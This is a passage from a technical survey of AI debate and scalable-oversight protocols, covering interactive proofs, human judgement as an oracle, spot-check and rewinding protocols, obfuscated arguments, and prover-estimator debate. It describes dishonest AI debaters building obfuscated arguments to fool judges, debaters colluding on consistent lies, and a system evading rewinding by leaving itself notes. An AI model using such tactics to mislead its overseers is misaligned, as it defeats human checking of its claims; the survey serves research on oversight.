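This is the same class that debate reaches, but the guarantee is stronger because it doesn't depend on an opponent. When the judge accepts, the claim is true unless the judge's coin tosses were unlucky. The prover must not be able to predict the tosses. A prover who knew that the judge would pick 0 could pass the check with a sum of 4 every time. A transcript is also not a certificate, because anyone who chooses the "random" numbers first can write a convincing one.

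A judge can verify every problem in NEXP by questioning two provers who may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate during the questioning. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved this result, *MIP = NEXP*. The *PCP theorem* is about written proofs. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* states it as NP = PCP(log n, 1), which means that every problem in NP has proofs that a judge can check by tossing at most a constant times log n coins and reading a constant number of bits of the proof, though the judge may read the whole input. A correct proof always passes, and if the claim is false, any supposed proof fails with probability at least 1/2.

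### Human judgement as an oracle

At the end of the sum-check protocol, the judge had to work out g(5, 7), which was easy because it had the polynomial. Suppose instead that x and y record whether a contract includes two optional clauses, and that a person decides whether the contract is acceptable. The person can answer for each of the four possible contracts, but no contract corresponds to x = 5 and y = 7, so the judge can't ask the person about that point.

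The judge could calculate the missing value from the person's four answers. If O(x, y) is 1 for an acceptable contract and 0 for an unacceptable one, the value at (5, 7) is

24 × O(0, 0) − 30 × O(1, 0) − 28 × O(0, 1) + 35 × O(1, 1).

If the person accepts every contract with at least one of the clauses, this gives −23, as before, which is 11 modulo 17. If the person had objected to having both, it would give −58, which is 10 modulo 17. The value depends on every answer, so with 50 optional clauses the judge would have to ask about all 2^50 possible contracts, which the protocol was supposed to avoid.

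In the 2025 post *The need to relativise in debate*, Geoffrey Irving, who co-proposed debate, and Simon Marshall drew a general lesson from this. They argue that theorists should model human judgement as an oracle, because we can put questions to people but cannot write their judgement down as a circuit or polynomial. As a rule of thumb, a result about interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it relativizes, that is, if it still holds when the judge and the provers all have access to the same oracle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses a similar model, in which a human can judge each step of an AI system's work.

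### Why one prover is not enough with an oracle

Chang and colleagues prove that IP ≠ PSPACE relative to almost all oracles. Their example is the problem of deciding whether the oracle contains an odd number of strings of length n. A machine with polynomial memory can go through the strings one by one and count. To see why no prover can convince a judge of the answer, let n be 100 and suppose the judge makes at most a million queries.

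1. There are about 10^30 strings of length 100, so for nearly all of them, the probability that the judge queries that string is tiny.
2. Suppose the number of strings in the oracle is odd, and a prover convinces the judge of this with probability greater than 2/3.
3. Change the oracle's answer on one string that the judge hardly ever queries. The number is now even.
4. If the prover keeps giving the same replies, the judge notices a difference only when it queries that string. So it still accepts with probability of nearly 2/3, when soundness requires less than 1/3.

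Any given judge therefore fails on a substantial share of oracles at every large enough length, and has zero probability of being right at all lengths. Chang and colleagues also show that, relative to almost all oracles, there are problems even in coNP that a single prover cannot handle, and they extend the results to several provers who cannot communicate.

The failure disappears if the judge can be only slightly more likely to accept true claims than false ones. Chang and colleagues define a class, IPP, in which the judge must accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, by any margin. IPP equals PSPACE relative to every oracle. The halving game with random halves suggests why, since it needs no polynomials and catches a liar with probability 2^(-100). But a judge would have to play about 2^100 games to detect a difference that small.

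Fortnow shows that the PCP theorem fails for another reason. Suppose the question is whether the oracle contains any string of length n^4. Any such string is a certificate, but a judge who reads only about n^2 bits of a proof can't read the whole string, and so can't ask the oracle about it. Fortnow's theorem holds for every fixed exponent in place of 2, even if the judge tosses polynomially many coins.

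He traces the failure of IP = PSPACE to algebra, since the theorem holds relative to oracles that also supply values like the one at (5, 7). Irving and Marshall use oracles to find out whether the judge can still carry out the protocol when it can only ask questions, not to guess what is true without oracles.

### Why debate survives

Alice and Bob can settle the odd-or-even question with the halving game, starting from Alice's count of the strings of length 100 in the oracle. After 100 rounds they disagree about one string, and the judge makes a single query to the oracle, or asks one question if the oracle is a person.

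The general theorem about debate also holds relative to every oracle. Its proof used quantified formulas, and Fortnow shows that if we let the clauses include queries to an oracle, evaluating these formulas is complete for PSPACE with the same oracle. Alice and Bob still choose the values, and the judge evaluates the formula with the oracle's help. *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) states that, relative to every oracle, debates with a judge who reads the whole transcript and tosses no coins decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

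They also show that reading less can break this guarantee. Without an oracle, a judge who tosses coins can decide every problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of a debate. Relative to a random oracle, n^k bits are not enough for any fixed k, even to decide all of NP, because the string the judge needs to ask the oracle about may be longer than n^k bits. The judge in the previous section who reads only log m + 3 bits has the same difficulty. That protocol relies on every gate having two inputs, but a gate that consults a person takes a whole question as input, and the judge would have to read all of it.

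Irving and Marshall compare what a polynomial-time judge needs in each case. RE, in the last row, contains the problems whose yes answers a program can eventually confirm, with no time limit.

| Class | Without an oracle | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers and cross-examination |
| RE | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers and pointers to texts of any length |

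In the middle column, the judge is safe even if all the provers lie, but in the last column the judge is safe only if the provers really compete and play well. Irving and Marshall acknowledge that this is a much stronger assumption.

A reader of the post worried that a malicious prover in the pointer protocol could keep the judge busy forever. Irving replied that the provers may have to do unlimited work beforehand, but the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial. He added that a malicious prover can't force an honest one to do much more work than it would otherwise need to.

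Irving and Marshall call their rule a heuristic, and say that passing it is necessary but not sufficient. The rule also doesn't apply when the judge is a program rather than a person. If a company trains a model to imitate the person's judgements, the rule becomes an explicit circuit and the sum-check method works again. But the judge then verifies the model's output, which may differ from the person's judgement.

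### When spot checks can replace the opponent

The proof about odd and even counts relies on a computation whose result changes whenever any one of the oracle's answers changes. Many computations are less sensitive. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers does not change the result, and they give single-prover protocols for robust computations. They want to avoid debate because it assumes that the two AI systems are equally able and have the right incentives, and that one of them argues for the truth.

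Their shortest protocol for robust computations has three main steps:

1. The prover carries out the computation and commits to a list of all the questions it asked the oracle and the answers it got.
2. The prover shows that, if the listed answers are right, the computation gives the claimed result. This step is about an explicit computation, so it doesn't need the oracle.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle.

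If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. The probability that the judge misses all of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14 percent. For ε = 1 percent, the judge asks 200 questions, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million.

The prover must not be able to change the list after seeing which entries the judge picks. Chen and colleagues ensure this with cryptography, so their protocol is safe only against provers who can't break the cryptography. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use the fact that whoever runs an AI system can save its state and restore it later. The judge restores the same saved state before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This resembles cross-examining several copies of the system, but it needs only one. The method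 fails if the system can leave itself notes somewhere the judge doesn't reset.

The oracle in Guan and colleagues' tests of their protocol was the image classifier that served as judge in the 2018 debate experiment. In computations with up to 2^26 oracle calls, about 67 million, the judge made a median of about 76 queries. The probability of accepting a false result was at most 2^(-40). By the formula above, 76 spot checks can achieve this only if a false result requires roughly 30 percent of the answers to be wrong, so these computations were very robust. The judge saved time only when the computation had more than about seven million oracle calls.

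Chen and colleagues have another protocol, for oracles that are polynomials of low degree, in which the judge needs only one query. The judge makes that query at a random point such as (5, 7), so the oracle could be a database whose values somebody has extended to such points, but not a person.

They argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on a single answer is unreliable, and asking several people and taking the majority can make a task more robust. This is reasonable for a question like whether most passages in a long report are accurate, but it doesn't help when a single item decides the question.

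Suppose one of the 10,000 clauses in a contract is harmful and the prover claims that none are. If a person reads 200 clauses chosen at random, there is a 2 percent chance that the harmful one is among them. Asking five people about each clause makes the answers more reliable, but still only one question in 10,000 is about the harmful clause. In a debate, an opponent who has found the harmful clause can point to it, and the person has to read only that one.

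## Debaters with limited computing power

In the PSPACE theorem, Alice keeps a true formula true by choosing the right value for each of her variables. Finding that value may require solving a PSPACE-complete problem, which nobody knows how to do in polynomial time. So the theorem doesn't establish how a debate between machines we could build would end. Limited computing power might weaken both sides equally, but a lie can also take much less computation to construct than to refute.

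### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, after further debates about physics questions, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often build long arguments with a serious flaw that neither side could find. An *obfuscated argument* fails because of a few wrong steps, but it has so many steps that random checks are unlikely to find a wrong one. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false but, without knowing where the flaw is, can only reply that every step has a small chance of being wrong.

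Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. If a number of this size has a divisor other than 1 and itself, the smallest one has at most 1,024 bits. So Alice splits the numbers up to that size into two ranges and claims that neither contains a divisor. A fast primality test shows Bob that at least one of these claims is false. But if he could always tell which range to challenge, he could factor the number by repeated halving, and nobody knows how to factor in polynomial time on a conventional computer. If he guesses wrong, Alice may spend the rest of the debate defending a true claim, and she can do this without knowing the divisor herself.

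Bob can offer his own argument, which consists of the result of the test and a proof that the test is correct. Alice can then copy his objection and say that some step of the proof is wrong but that she can't tell which. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater objects to the other's without identifying a specific flaw. Bob's argument is correct at every step, but almost all of Alice's steps are correct too.

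Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because Bob might convince the judge that an error in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried about the physics questions. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied, and these arguments looked no different from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and two that they had expanded less than halfway had about 30 claims each. The judge often had to be 99 percent sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

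The general recipe is to rely on subclaims that are about 50 percent likely to be true if the conclusion is false. In the version for formal logic, Alice defends a false statement F by picking a statement A that neither debater can settle, then arguing for "A" and for "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false. She then defends "A" using another unsettled statement, B, and "if A, then F" using a third, C. This gives four claims, and again exactly one is false.

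| Facts that neither debater knows | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false, B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
| A is true, C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| A is true, C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

If A, B and C are like independent coin tosses to the debaters, each of the four claims is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 levels there are about a million claims, and Bob can still only guess which one is false.

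Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust debate only on problems in MA, the version of NP whose verifier may toss coins and has a small chance of error. An argument that the debaters can write out and search in full is a kind of certificate, and the hope was that debate would work on problems far beyond those with certificates. They add that an expert can often be justifiably 90 percent sure of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

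The evidence from these experiments has limits. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, one of the researchers replied that nobody had tested this systematically.

### Debates in which honesty is affordable

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by restricting the questions. They assume that a program can settle the question in T steps, some of which put a question to a person. The program could be a set of instructions in ordinary language, and the person is an oracle, as in the previous section. A debate is *doubly efficient* if it meets two conditions:

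- The honest debater runs in polynomial time and wins with probability above 1/2, by a fixed margin, against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This has to hold whichever side is honest.
- The judge takes time roughly proportional to the length of the input and of one question to the person, and asks few such questions, ideally a fixed number however large T is.

The debaters can also use the oracle, and their questions don't count as human work. Their access to it represents an AI system's ability to predict what a person would say. During training, only the judge's questions go to real people. After training, the two systems still debate, but without consulting a person, and users accept Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

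**Theorem (halving).** If a program decides a problem in T steps using S memory cells, then a debate can decide the same problem with the honest debater taking on the order of T log T steps and the judge taking on the order of S log T steps and asking a constant number of questions.

The debate is the halving game from the PSPACE section. Alice gives the program's configuration at the midpoint, and Bob picks a half. Picking the right half was the hard part in the original game, but here Bob can run the program himself. He picks the first half if Alice's midpoint is wrong and the second if it is right. Even if he reruns the program in every round, he needs only about T log T steps. But the judge has to read a whole configuration in each round. For a run of 10^12 steps with a million memory cells, the judge reads about 40 million cells over 40 rounds.

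**Theorem (full transcript).** With cross-examination, the judge's time falls to the order of l log T, where l is the length of a question to the person. The honest debater still needs on the order of T log T steps, and the number of questions is still constant.

1. Alice writes out every step of the program's run, including her predictions of the person's answers.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
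3. The judge reads that step and the parts of the transcript it depends on. If the step is an answer from the person, the judge asks the person.

The judge can skip the rest of the transcript because the rules of cross-examination here allow selective reading.

The method also works when Alice first has to come up with something to defend, such as a research plan. She writes out the plan, and the two sides argue about the program that checks it. This covers every problem in NP with a human oracle, but the time limit on the honest debater no longer includes the time needed to find the plan.

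### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the oracle as random. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw, which is a matter of judgement. Suppose Alice excludes a study and says that three quarters of raters would find such a flaw. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters.

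The full protocol goes through the program's run one bit at a time.

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is at most Alice's probability, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. Bob may stop at any bit and dispute the probability. The judge then estimates it by repeated sampling and decides who was right.
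4. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict.

As long as one of the two numbers is truly random, their sum is random too. This prevents Alice from reporting that 1,000 fair coin tosses all came up heads, which solves the problem Irving and colleagues left open in 2018.

She could still cheat by shifting many probabilities slightly, each by too little for the judge to notice. How much this affects the verdict depends on the program. A program is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the probability of every answer by at most ε changes the probability of the final verdict by at most Kε. For example, a program that picks one of 1,000 passages at random and queries whether it is accurate has K = 1. A program that queries all 1,000 and outputs yes only if every answer is yes can have K = 1,000, because a one-in-a-million chance of a mistaken no on each answer gives the verdict about a one-in-a-thousand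 chance of being wrong.

**Theorem (noisy answers).** If a K-Lipschitz program decides a problem in T steps, then the honest debater wins a debate with cross-examination with probability at least 3/5. The honest debater takes on the order of K^2 T log T steps, and the judge asks on the order of K^2 questions.

The 3/5 figure is low partly because the program may be right only two-thirds of the time. Taking the majority verdict of roughly 130 independent debates reduces the error to about 1 percent.

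The number of questions doesn't depend on T, but it can be very large. For K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require the judge to detect an error of 1/600 in a probability, which takes about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The theorem requires only that some constant works, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues used different constants when they checked a version of it in Lean. For larger K, the guarantee saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T. The program that needs 1,000 yeses gains nothing, because K^2 is a million.

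### When the transcript is too long to write

All three theorems require a transcript of polynomial length in which a person could check every step, given enough time. To let honest debaters run in polynomial time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give up the exponentially long computations that allow debate to decide problems in PSPACE.

Even a polynomial-length argument can be too long for a debater to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned a fast heuristic from its training data. A justification that a person could check might be about as long as the training data. If human judgement and the heuristic are both ordinary computations, there should be a human-checkable version of the heuristic that is only polynomially longer, but the model may be unable to write it out.

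Alice can shorten the transcript by expanding only the step that Bob disputes. Suppose the AI's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check. The full transcript has a million steps, but if Alice expands only one of the original steps, she writes 2,000, counting the original 1,000. However, Bob has to know which of the original steps is wrong, so Alice can use an obfuscated argument again.

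Bob could test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the factoring example, he can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a divisor in a given range. Because he knows the factors, he can expose a false answer. This test works only if Bob can create problems he knows the answers to and Alice can't distinguish them from the real ones. He can't do this if, for example, the task is to find a string that a cryptographic hash function turns into a fixed pattern, because he would have to do the same hard search as anyone else to get a solved example.

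### Probabilities instead of a search

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and splits her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each subclaim is to be true and how their truth values are related, but he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then chooses which subclaim to examine next. After d levels of splitting, a person judges the last subclaim.

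In each round, Alice predicts whether Bob's earlier probability for the current claim was too low or too high. The probabilities he gives for the subclaims imply a new probability for that claim. She gains the difference between the old and new probabilities if the change is in the direction she predicted, and loses it otherwise. In the last round, the person's answer replaces the new probability. Later rounds count for more, so Bob can't profit by lying early and then switching to the truth.

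Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can consistently hold that the main claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each subclaim has a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice sends one subclaim to the person and predicts that Bob's 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages to zero. To gain on average, she would need to know more about where the flaw is than Bob's probabilities reflect.

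**Theorem (prover-estimator debate).** Let ρ be a number that measures how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors in its subclaims.

- If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument meets the condition on ρ described below, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. The theorem allows for a small share of questions on which these conditions fail.
- For every strategy Alice could use and every η > 0, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs a circuit with on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d^2 / η^2 gates, each of which may consult Alice's strategy.

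So if Alice must commit to a strategy before Bob finds his best reply, she does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. This guarantee holds only on average over questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

The bound on Bob's circuit limits how many subclaims Alice can use at once, because the factor q × 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims and about 10^10 for ten. As in the Karp–Lipton theorem, the proof shows that a good small circuit exists but gives no practical way to build it. The proof starts with an estimator that treats all combinations of answers as equally likely, and corrects its probabilities whenever Alice has some way to tell them from the truth. It shows that this process soon ends, but each correction uses the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. Training would have to find the circuit by other means.

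The protocol covers problems for which both yes and no answers have proofs that a program can check with a person's help. If the program must check the proofs in polynomial time without the person, these problems form the class NP ∩ coNP, so the protocol doesn't recover PSPACE. Its advantage over the full-transcript method is that nobody has to write out the whole proof.

### Why the argument must be stable

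An argument is *ρ-stable* if, at every level, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. This must hold however the errors are related to one another.

Suppose the claim is that most of 600 studies show a drug to be effective, and 400 of them do. The claim fails only if at least 100 of those 400, a quarter, are wrong. So if each study has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4 percent chance of failing, and ρ = 4. But a proof with 100 steps fails if any step is wrong. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ = 100.

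A dishonest Bob could exploit such a proof even if every step is correct. He says that exactly one step is wrong and gives each step a 1 percent chance of being the wrong one. Whichever step an honest Alice examines, his probability is off by only 0.01, so she earns very little for exposing him. An honest Bob gives the same reply to an obfuscated argument. Because the protocol can't distinguish the two cases, it rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are correct.

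Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's payoff low even when her argument is unstable. This improves on earlier recursive debates. But Barnes and Christiano wanted to accept sound arguments with many essential steps as well as reject unsound ones, and this protocol does not do both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Nobody knows how many important questions fall neatly into these two groups.

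The 2025 version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found the error and then joined as authors. The July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

### Choosing a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a newer protocol that handles the same stable arguments with stronger guarantees. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each one. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If this sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and they repeat the process on it. A person judges the last subclaim.

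Bob gives each subclaim a weight and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. He chooses the weights so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all weights as small as possible. This smallest sum is called the *fractional block sensitivity*, and an argument is ρ-stable exactly when the sum is at most ρ at every level. In the drug example, Bob gives each of the 400 favourable studies a weight of 1/100 and the others a weight of 0. Any errors that destroy the majority include at least 100 favourable studies, so their total weight is at least 1. The sum of all weights is 4, so if Alice's claim is false, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a study that she got wrong.

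**Theorem (random choice).** If Alice's answer to the original question is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does. If her answer is right and she can give correct answers at every level of a ρ-stable argument, she always wins.

On the order of ρ^d log n debates are therefore enough to expose a wrong answer with high probability. For ρ = 4 and five levels, each debate exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/1,024, so about 4,700 debates are enough to expose it with 99 percent probability. If each claim split into 600 subclaims, the argument would have about 8 × 10^13 claims at the bottom level.

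This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is Alice's best strategy whatever Bob does, and Bob's method works against any Alice. Bob needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the answers, not which of them are wrong.

A judge who can calculate the weights could therefore replace Bob by tossing coins. This is close to the spot checks of Chen and colleagues, whose robustness condition corresponds to giving every answer the same weight. An opponent with some idea of where the flaw is is still useful because it can go straight there, and an honest Alice wins whichever subclaim the opponent picks.

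The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Suppose there are d levels, the conclusion at every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all questions at the bottom are different. A checker that is right with probability 1 − ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d of them. For ρ = 4, five levels and a 1 percent error rate, that is about 1,000 questions. If it asks fewer, there is some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion and that the checker would probably never ask about.

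The lower bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it is consistent with the full-transcript theorem, in which the judge asks a constant number of questions but Bob may have to check every step. If the tree has q^d claims at the bottom, the debaters need on the order of q^d steps to save the human's time. Random choice makes the debaters' work feasible but requires many more human answers.

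Those answers also have to be right. If the person misjudged one question in a thousand, an honest Alice in the example would lose about one debate in a thousand, which is roughly how often the theorem guarantees that a dishonest Alice would lose. When every step of an argument matters, ρ equals q, so random choice is no better than searching the whole tree. The lower bound implies that to improve on this, researchers would need to know more about human judgement than the answers people give to individual questions.

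In the table, T is the number of steps in the program, q the number of subclaims at each level and d the number of levels. All rows after the first also assume that an honest debater can predict human answers well enough to play its part.

| Protocol | Debaters' power | Problems reached | Questions to a person | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited on both sides | PSPACE | At most polynomially many | Both sides play optimally |
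| Halving | Honest side about T log T steps, dishonest side unlimited | Programs with T steps and limited memory | Constant | The honest side can run the whole program; human answers are fixed |
| Full transcript | Same as halving | Programs with T steps; NP if Alice has a certificate | Constant | Same as halving, plus cross-examination |
| Noisy answers | Honest side about K^2 T log T steps, dishonest side unlimited | K-Lipschitz programs; MA if Alice has a certificate | Order K^2 | Cross-examination; K well below √T for any saving |
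| Prover-estimator | Bob needs somewhat more than Alice | Problems with checkable proofs of both yes and no, if the argument is stable | One per debate, over order ρ^d debates for a useful training signal | Alice can answer every subclaim; training finds a good Bob; guarantee holds on average |
| Random choice (2026) | Honest Alice can answer every subclaim, honest Bob can calculate sensitivity, dishonest side unlimited | Problems with stable arguments | Order ρ^d log n | Human answers are right; ρ well below q for any saving |

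## What class membership does not say about a real judge

A complexity class describes how work grows as inputs get longer. A person judging a debate has a fixed number of hours and some mistaken beliefs, and the debaters are trained systems that must find out what this person will accept. Several objections to using complexity classes start from these facts, some much stronger than others.

### A judge with a fixed number of hours

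Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* assumes a human who can solve every problem in P and nothing harder. A reader objected in the comments that this both understates and overstates what people can do. People can solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although SAT is NP-complete. With three options per clause, there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 ways to pick one from each of nine clauses, and a sensible person needs to try only a few. Nobody can multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. At one multiplication a second, it would take about 32,000 years.

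A debate can take too long to judge even when the length of its transcript is polynomial in the length of the question. Suppose a question of n words leads to a transcript of n^2 words, and the judge reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. A question of 300 words then takes less than a day to judge, but one of 3,000 words takes 75 days.

Another reader pointed out that a fast algorithm may exist without anyone knowing it. Suppose people have no good method for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design, and a general AI system invents one. The problem was in P all along, so a comparison of complexity classes doesn't show the AI's advantage, which was that it could write the program.

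One defender of the approach replied that the theorems are like convergence proofs for learning algorithms. Those proofs assume unlimited data and computing power, but the defender still trusts an algorithm more if it has such a proof. This is reasonable if the mechanism in the proof also works at human scale, which we can find out only by counting the rounds or human answers it needs. The halving game does well, since it settles a dispute about 10^12 steps in 40 rounds. The protocol for noisy answers does badly with its published constants, because the judge needs about 20 million human answers to a single question.

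### Worst cases and typical cases

A problem counts as NP-complete because of its hardest inputs. SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables that come from checking chip designs, but they fail on some specially constructed formulas with a few hundred. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that typical inputs are hard, because nobody has been able to derive *average-case* hardness from P ≠ NP. A problem is hard on average if no fast algorithm can solve most of its inputs, which depends on how those inputs arise. Cryptographers need this kind of hardness because they have to generate numbers that are hard to factor, not just know that such numbers exist.

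Lechner and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a quantum Turing machine can efficiently simulate any computer that anyone could build. They conclude that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. This conclusion also depends on the unproved belief that quantum computers can't solve those cases in polynomial time. When an AI system seems to solve an NP-hard problem, as AlphaFold does when it predicts the shapes of proteins, they suspect that it has learned something about the inputs that occur in nature. If so, the debaters' main advantage over the judge may be their knowledge more than their computing power.

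Theorists still have a good reason to study the worst case. Even when the user chooses the question, a dishonest debater chooses its own arguments and can look for the rare cases that nobody can settle, as in an obfuscated argument. If typical cases are easy, we can expect honest debaters to find many right answers, but dishonest debaters may still fool the judge.

### Can a physical machine play optimally?

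The objection from feasibility, which an earlier section mentioned, concerns *equilibrium* strategies, where neither debater could do better by changing its own strategy. The reader who raised it set it out roughly as follows:

1. We can't build physical machines that solve problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, debate, amplification and similar proposals would solve problems outside P.
3. So we can't build machines that play the equilibrium strategies.
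4. The existing arguments that these proposals are safe are about equilibrium strategies.
5. So those arguments would not establish that the systems we actually train are safe.

Step 1 drew the most replies. It is literally false, since an ordinary computer can run an exponential-time program on a short input. The objector answered that "can" meant "can in practice", and that a laptop is strictly a finite-state machine anyway. Another commenter read P as a stand-in for whatever people can solve, which turns step 1 into the much less plausible claim that no machine can solve problems that people can't. The literal reading has a similar problem, because Hubinger's model assumes that people can solve everything in P, and combined with step 1 this would mean that no machine could outdo a person. The commenter would drop the assumption about people. The objector was inclined to accept a weaker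 version of step 1, that AI can speed up human thought by at most a polynomial factor.

Step 2 needs P ≠ PSPACE, and it doesn't apply to doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side runs in polynomial time.

Even if step 3 is right, a machine could still play optimally on every question people actually ask it. But someone would have to show that it does, and the PSPACE theorem doesn't help with that.

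Irving and colleagues had already written in 2018 that their complexity arguments were "analogies only" and that they did not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. They concluded only that, in theory, the judge's feedback need not limit the system, and that the limits would come instead from the size of the models and our ability to train them. The feasibility objection does not refute this conclusion, but it does rule out using the PSPACE theorem as a safety guarantee for a trained system.

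Irving and colleagues describe a possible training cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and, because they no longer meet lies, forget how to expose them. The first debater to go back to lying would then win. Trainers can keep older versions of the debaters as opponents to break such cycles, but this doesn't always work.

### Learning what the judge accepts

The debaters in Lechner and colleagues' model have to infer the judge's rule from its verdicts. They have a list of rules the judge might be using, but nobody tells them the right answers. A *mistake* is a round in which the Proposer picks the wrong answer, whatever the verdict.

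The debaters' objectives matter a great deal. Suppose they repeatedly debate one question, whose answer is 0 or 1. The Proposer has one strong argument and one weak one. After the strong argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever the Responder says. After the weak one, the judge gives whichever answer the Responder names. At the start, the debaters don't know which answer is right or which argument is strong.

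Suppose each debater tries to minimise the number of rounds it would lose in the worst case. The Responder might face a Proposer who is right and argues well every time, so in the worst case it loses every round whatever it does. By this measure all its strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with the Proposer. With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the Responder always agrees, the Proposer wins every round and has no reason to change, so the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 rounds is at least 250.

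Lechner and colleagues suggest that debaters minimise *regret* instead. The Responder's regret leaves out the rounds in which the Proposer gave the right answer and argued for it so well that no reply could have won. A Responder with no regret contradicts the Proposer every time. The Proposer then loses with every combination of answer and argument except the right one, and tries 1.5 wrong combinations on average. In general, the debaters can't make more mistakes than their total regret, because the Proposer is right in every round that the Responder's regret leaves out, and every other round adds to the loser's regret.

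But low regret may be impossible. In another example, one special question has an unknown answer, which the judge announces whatever the debaters argue. The answer to every other question is 0, but to defend it against a good Responder, the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments works, and the right one varies from question to question. If every question is new, the Proposer can't expect to win more than half the rounds. So a Proposer who tosses a coin whenever the special question comes up still does as well as possible in the worst case. If that question comes up every time, this Proposer keeps getting it wrong half the time. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they answer 0 to everything else and remember the judge's first verdict on the special question.

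The example shows that minimising worst-case regret does not guarantee learning. Competing debaters could still learn, because a competing Proposer could remember the verdict too without making its worst case any worse. The example is therefore weaker evidence against competition than it may seem.

This model also makes cooperation easier than it would be in practice. The cooperating debaters both aim to make as few mistakes as possible, but a trainer who doesn't know the right answers can't reward them for that. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, and saw a similar problem. Without an independent definition of honesty, the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies.

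### When some verdicts are wrong

Let d be the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters with a deterministic strategy can guarantee when the judge always follows its rule. Suppose that up to k of the verdicts are wrong.

In ordinary online learning, the learner receives the correct label after each prediction, and k wrong labels cause roughly k extra mistakes. The bound is k plus terms of order √(kL) + L, where L, the *Littlestone dimension*, plays a role similar to d's. Lechner and colleagues prove that wrong labels can cause more mistakes in a debate. For every d, there are judging problems in which every learner makes on the order of kd mistakes.

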